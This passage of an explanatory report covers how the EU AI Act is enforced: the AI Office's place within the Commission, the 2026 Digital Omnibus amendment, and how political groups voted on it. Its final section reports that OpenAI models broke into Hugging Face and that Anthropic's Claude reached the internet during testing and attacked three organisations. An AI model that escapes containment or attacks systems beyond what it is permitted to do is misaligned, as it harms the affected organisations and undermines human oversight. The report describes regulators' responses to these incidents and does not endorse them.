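|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the office | Independent EU body with legal personality | Part of the Commission, with no legal personality |
| Who directs it | An executive director, whom the management board appoints | The Commission, through its digital department |
| Who votes | One national regulator per country on the management board; the Commission has no vote | No management board; one representative per country votes on the separate AI Board, which only advises |
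| Power to investigate | The office coordinates joint investigations, but national authorities hold the powers | The Commission investigates general-purpose models; national authorities investigate most AI systems |
| Power to fine | National authorities only; up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for breaches of the rules on foundation models | The Commission fines developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%; member states set and impose fines for other breaches |
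| National authorities | One supervisory authority per country, whose members may not take instructions | One or more market surveillance authorities and one or more notifying authorities; one single point of contact |
| Advisory forum | Advises the office; meets at least four times a year | Advises the AI Board and the Commission; meets at least twice a year |
| Scientific panel | No separate panel, but a pool of experts that authorities can use | Independent experts whom the Commission selects; they can issue alerts and help national authorities |

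Parliament kept the advisory forum, the requirement that it balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and the fifteen-day limit for correcting a system. It also kept the pool of experts, which the Council had wanted too. Its proposal for a single national authority was reduced to a single point of contact. Parliament lost all the provisions that would have made the office independent: legal personality, a board of national regulators and a director who could not take instructions. It also lost the right to call the director to a hearing.

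The law went further on enforcement than Parliament's text, because the Commission can itself investigate and fine a model's developer, which the proposed AI Office could not. In this it resembles the co-rapporteurs' draft of April 2022, although that draft covered widespread breaches by any AI system. The result was arguably better than Parliament's proposal for those who mainly wanted a strong EU enforcer, but clearly worse for those who wanted that enforcer to be independent of the Commission.

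### The reviews due in 2028, 2029 and 2031

Parliament also got its reviews. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028 how well the AI Office is working, whether it has enough powers, and whether to "upgrade" it and give it more resources. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, a broader report must assess "the possible need for a Union agency" to fix any problems in enforcement. Another report on enforcement is due by 2 August 2031 and must include a proposal on the subject "where appropriate".

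The Commission must write these reports, but it does not have to propose an agency. It must take the views of Parliament, the Council and the AI Board into account, but it will be judging an office that is part of itself. If it proposed an independent agency, it would be proposing to give up some of its own powers.

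## Enforcement since 2024 and the amendment of 2026

In May 2024 the Commission announced that its AI Office would have about 140 staff, but in 2025 it put the number at just over 125. Far fewer were available to investigate a developer, because three of the office's five units worked on research, innovation and uses of AI for the public good. Of the other two, one dealt with regulation and compliance and the other with the safety of the most capable models.

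### The missing national authorities

Member states were slower. Each had to name its authorities and its single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from Parliament's research service. Some governments may have chosen an authority without yet notifying the Commission, but companies in most of the EU still could not look up whom to contact.

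Some delay was harmless while few of the AI Act's rules applied. But when Parliament and the Council amended the Act in June 2026, they cited the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as a reason to postpone more of the rules. They moved the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

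The independent office that Parliament proposed in 2023 would have had the same problem, because national regulators were to fill its management board and carry out all its investigations, and many governments would have had nobody to send. The Commission could at least prepare to supervise general-purpose models without waiting for those governments.

### Benifei's letter and the monitoring group

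Parliament had wanted the right to call the office's director to a hearing but did not get it, so members relied on less formal means. In July 2024 Benifei and other members wrote to the AI Office and asked it to open up to civil society and academia. The office was preparing a code of practice, a voluntary document that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the law. That autumn the Commission named independent experts from the EU, the United States and Canada to lead the drafting, though the letter may not have changed its plans.

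Parliament also set up a group to monitor how the Commission and member states apply the AI Act. Benifei co-chairs it for the Internal Market Committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, for the Civil Liberties Committee. Kroet reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that most of its discussions were likely to be behind closed doors. The group gives Benifei, one of the law's main authors, regular contact with the officials who enforce it. But the group cannot set the AI Office's budget, choose its head or tell it to open a case, and closed meetings make it hard for outsiders to judge what the group achieves.

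### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. Most of the public debate concerned its later deadlines for high-risk systems, but the proposal would also give the Commission's AI Office more to supervise.

The office already had powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission now wanted it to take over supervision of those systems, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a social network of that size added a chatbot, for example, the Commission would check it under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, instead of leaving the AI Act check to a national authority.

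### The positions of the Council and Parliament

Cyprus held the Council's presidency in the first half of 2026. Its first compromise required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected an infringement. Its second allowed the office to do so but did not require it, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported.

The practical case for this change is that a small office that has to pursue every reasonable suspicion may have too few people left for the most serious cases. But a duty to open proceedings would have made it harder for the Commission to spare a company for political reasons. That protection matters more for an office inside the Commission than for an independent agency.

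The same draft also strengthened the office by giving inspectors powers similar to those in competition cases, with access to a company's premises, documents, data and employees. Companies could ignore a "simple request" for information, but risked a fine if they answered with distorted data.

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026. It wanted the AI Office to have adequate staff, money and technical resources, including enough people who understand AI in depth, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. As in 2023, Parliament gave no numbers.

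For very large platforms, Parliament also wanted the authority in the country of the platform's main establishment to be able to act if the Commission had not opened proceedings over an infringement. This would have limited the damage if the Commission chose to do nothing, but many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the fallback would often have depended on the Irish authority. In 2023 Parliament had preferred to give the lead to the authority in the country where the infringement took place.

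Parliament kept enforcement and the promotion of AI in the same office. Its text required the office to promote innovation and competitiveness, as well as fundamental rights, while enforcing the law. The Commission had given the office a similar mix of tasks in 2024.

### The final text

The Council adopted the agreed text on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026), and it entered into force in July. The final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two kinds of AI system. National authorities can no longer themselves enforce the AI Act against the providers of these systems.

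The first kind is a system based on a general-purpose model from the system's own provider or from another company in the same undertaking, meaning the business as a whole. The Commission's proposal had mentioned only the same provider, so a company could have avoided the office by developing the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

Several systems of this kind stay with national authorities:

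- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply
- certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

The second kind is a system that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine. The four exceptions do not apply to this kind. For both kinds, the office supervises the provider, and it supervises a user of the system only if that user belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities still supervise other businesses that use the system.

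The office "may" start an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, so the Council's change was kept. It has less discretion at the end of a case. If it finds a breach, it must adopt a decision saying so, although it can instead close a case by making a company's own commitments binding. National authorities can also ask it to look into a suspected breach, and within four months it must say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. This procedure replaced Parliament's fallback for platforms, and it doesn't let a national authority take over the case if the office declines to act.

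The office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if a company resists. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot demand the office's case file. The office can also impose fines, and it can charge penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate.

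Parliament secured a provision in Article 64 that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". This is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so Parliament and the Council still have to approve the funding each year. A recital adds that the Commission should assign enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it sets no target. The office can recover the costs of a case from a company that broke the rules, which may help later, but it cannot use that money to hire inspectors before it has a case. Fines go into the general EU budget.

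The new articles leave the AI Office inside the Commission. They often name the office where the 2024 law would have named the Commission, which can make the office look more separate than it is.

### The hiring software after the amendment

The duties that would apply to the hiring software in the earlier example now start on 2 December 2027. If the company used another developer's model and sells the software separately from any very large platform, the Spanish authority remains in charge and can still get into a dispute with Austria.

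If the company used its own model, Spain can no longer order it to correct the software. The Spanish authority has to send the AI Office a request, through Spain's single point of contact, with the facts and the rules it believes the company broke. Other countries' missing contact points could therefore become an obstacle. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. If it acts, it can make one decision for the whole EU, and Austria cannot block that decision even if it considers the software lawful. The office only has to notify a country's authority before it restricts the software there.

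This removes much of the risk of uneven enforcement that the Socialists and Democrats had worried about since 2020. It also makes Spain more dependent on the Commission. If the AI Office declines to act, the Spanish authority can still investigate the employers that use the software, but not the company that trained it on biased hiring decisions.

### The position of the Socialists and Democrats

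The group opposed the amendment before the Commission had formally proposed it. Responding to a leaked draft, it warned Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in a letter made public on 11 November 2025 not to simplify the rules at the expense of legal certainty, fundamental rights or "enforcement capacity". Stieffatre reports in *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms* that the group rejected any reopening of the AI Act. The letter covered several digital laws, including the GDPR, so "enforcement capacity" did not refer only to the AI Office.

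Four months later, most of the group voted to reopen the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists 101 Socialists and Democrats in favour, two against and three abstaining. Three of the 101, all French, later recorded that they had meant to abstain. Benifei did not take part in this vote.

The votes on Article 75, which sets out the AI Office's role, are more relevant to enforcement. The far-right group Patriots for Europe proposed deleting the planned change to the article. Parliament rejected the deletion by 443 votes to 195, and every Socialist and Democrat who voted opposed it. All but two also supported the wording that reserved the fallback for the platform's home country. So the group accepted a larger role for the Commission, at least as part of a compromise with other groups.

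In June Parliament approved the final agreement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The group again voted mostly in favour, by 114 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French Socialists largely abstained.

Three groups on the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, so the centre-left was not the main reason for the smaller majority. Piotr Müller of the Conservatives and Reformists had said the amendment did not simplify the rules enough, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

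The final votes covered the whole amendment, including a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. A member could have voted for it because of the ban or the new deadlines, without caring who supervises chatbots. The votes therefore do not show that the group had given up on an independent agency.

But it does not seem to have asked for one again. Stieffatre's account of the letter includes no such demand. The European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) shows that the Left and three groups on the right tabled the group amendments voted on in March, and that the Socialists and Democrats tabled none. They could have raised the idea in committee, where members settled most of the text, but the committees' version kept the office inside the Commission. The group had also begun by rejecting any change to the AI Act, which left it badly placed to ask for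 a much larger one. It may have preferred to wait for the review of the office in 2028.

### The first cases against model developers

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The first cases are likely to concern events from the same summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

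In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the request as the first test of the rules.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the two incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about this in October. The law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so during internal research. The answer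 may largely depend on whether the models were already on the market. OpenAI's disclosure came before the Commission's powers began, but developers had been required to comply since August 2025.

The requests give some support to the Spanish presidency's 2023 argument that an office inside the Commission would make the best use of existing resources. The Commission sent them within about ten weeks of gaining its powers, when a new agency might still have been recruiting. But the Commission also decides whether to take further action against two American companies while it handles the EU's trade relations with the United States, and this conflict of interest is the usual argument for an independent agency.

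Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. Stanciuc gives no reason for the possible delay, so there is no basis for attributing it to politics. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation of either company. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.
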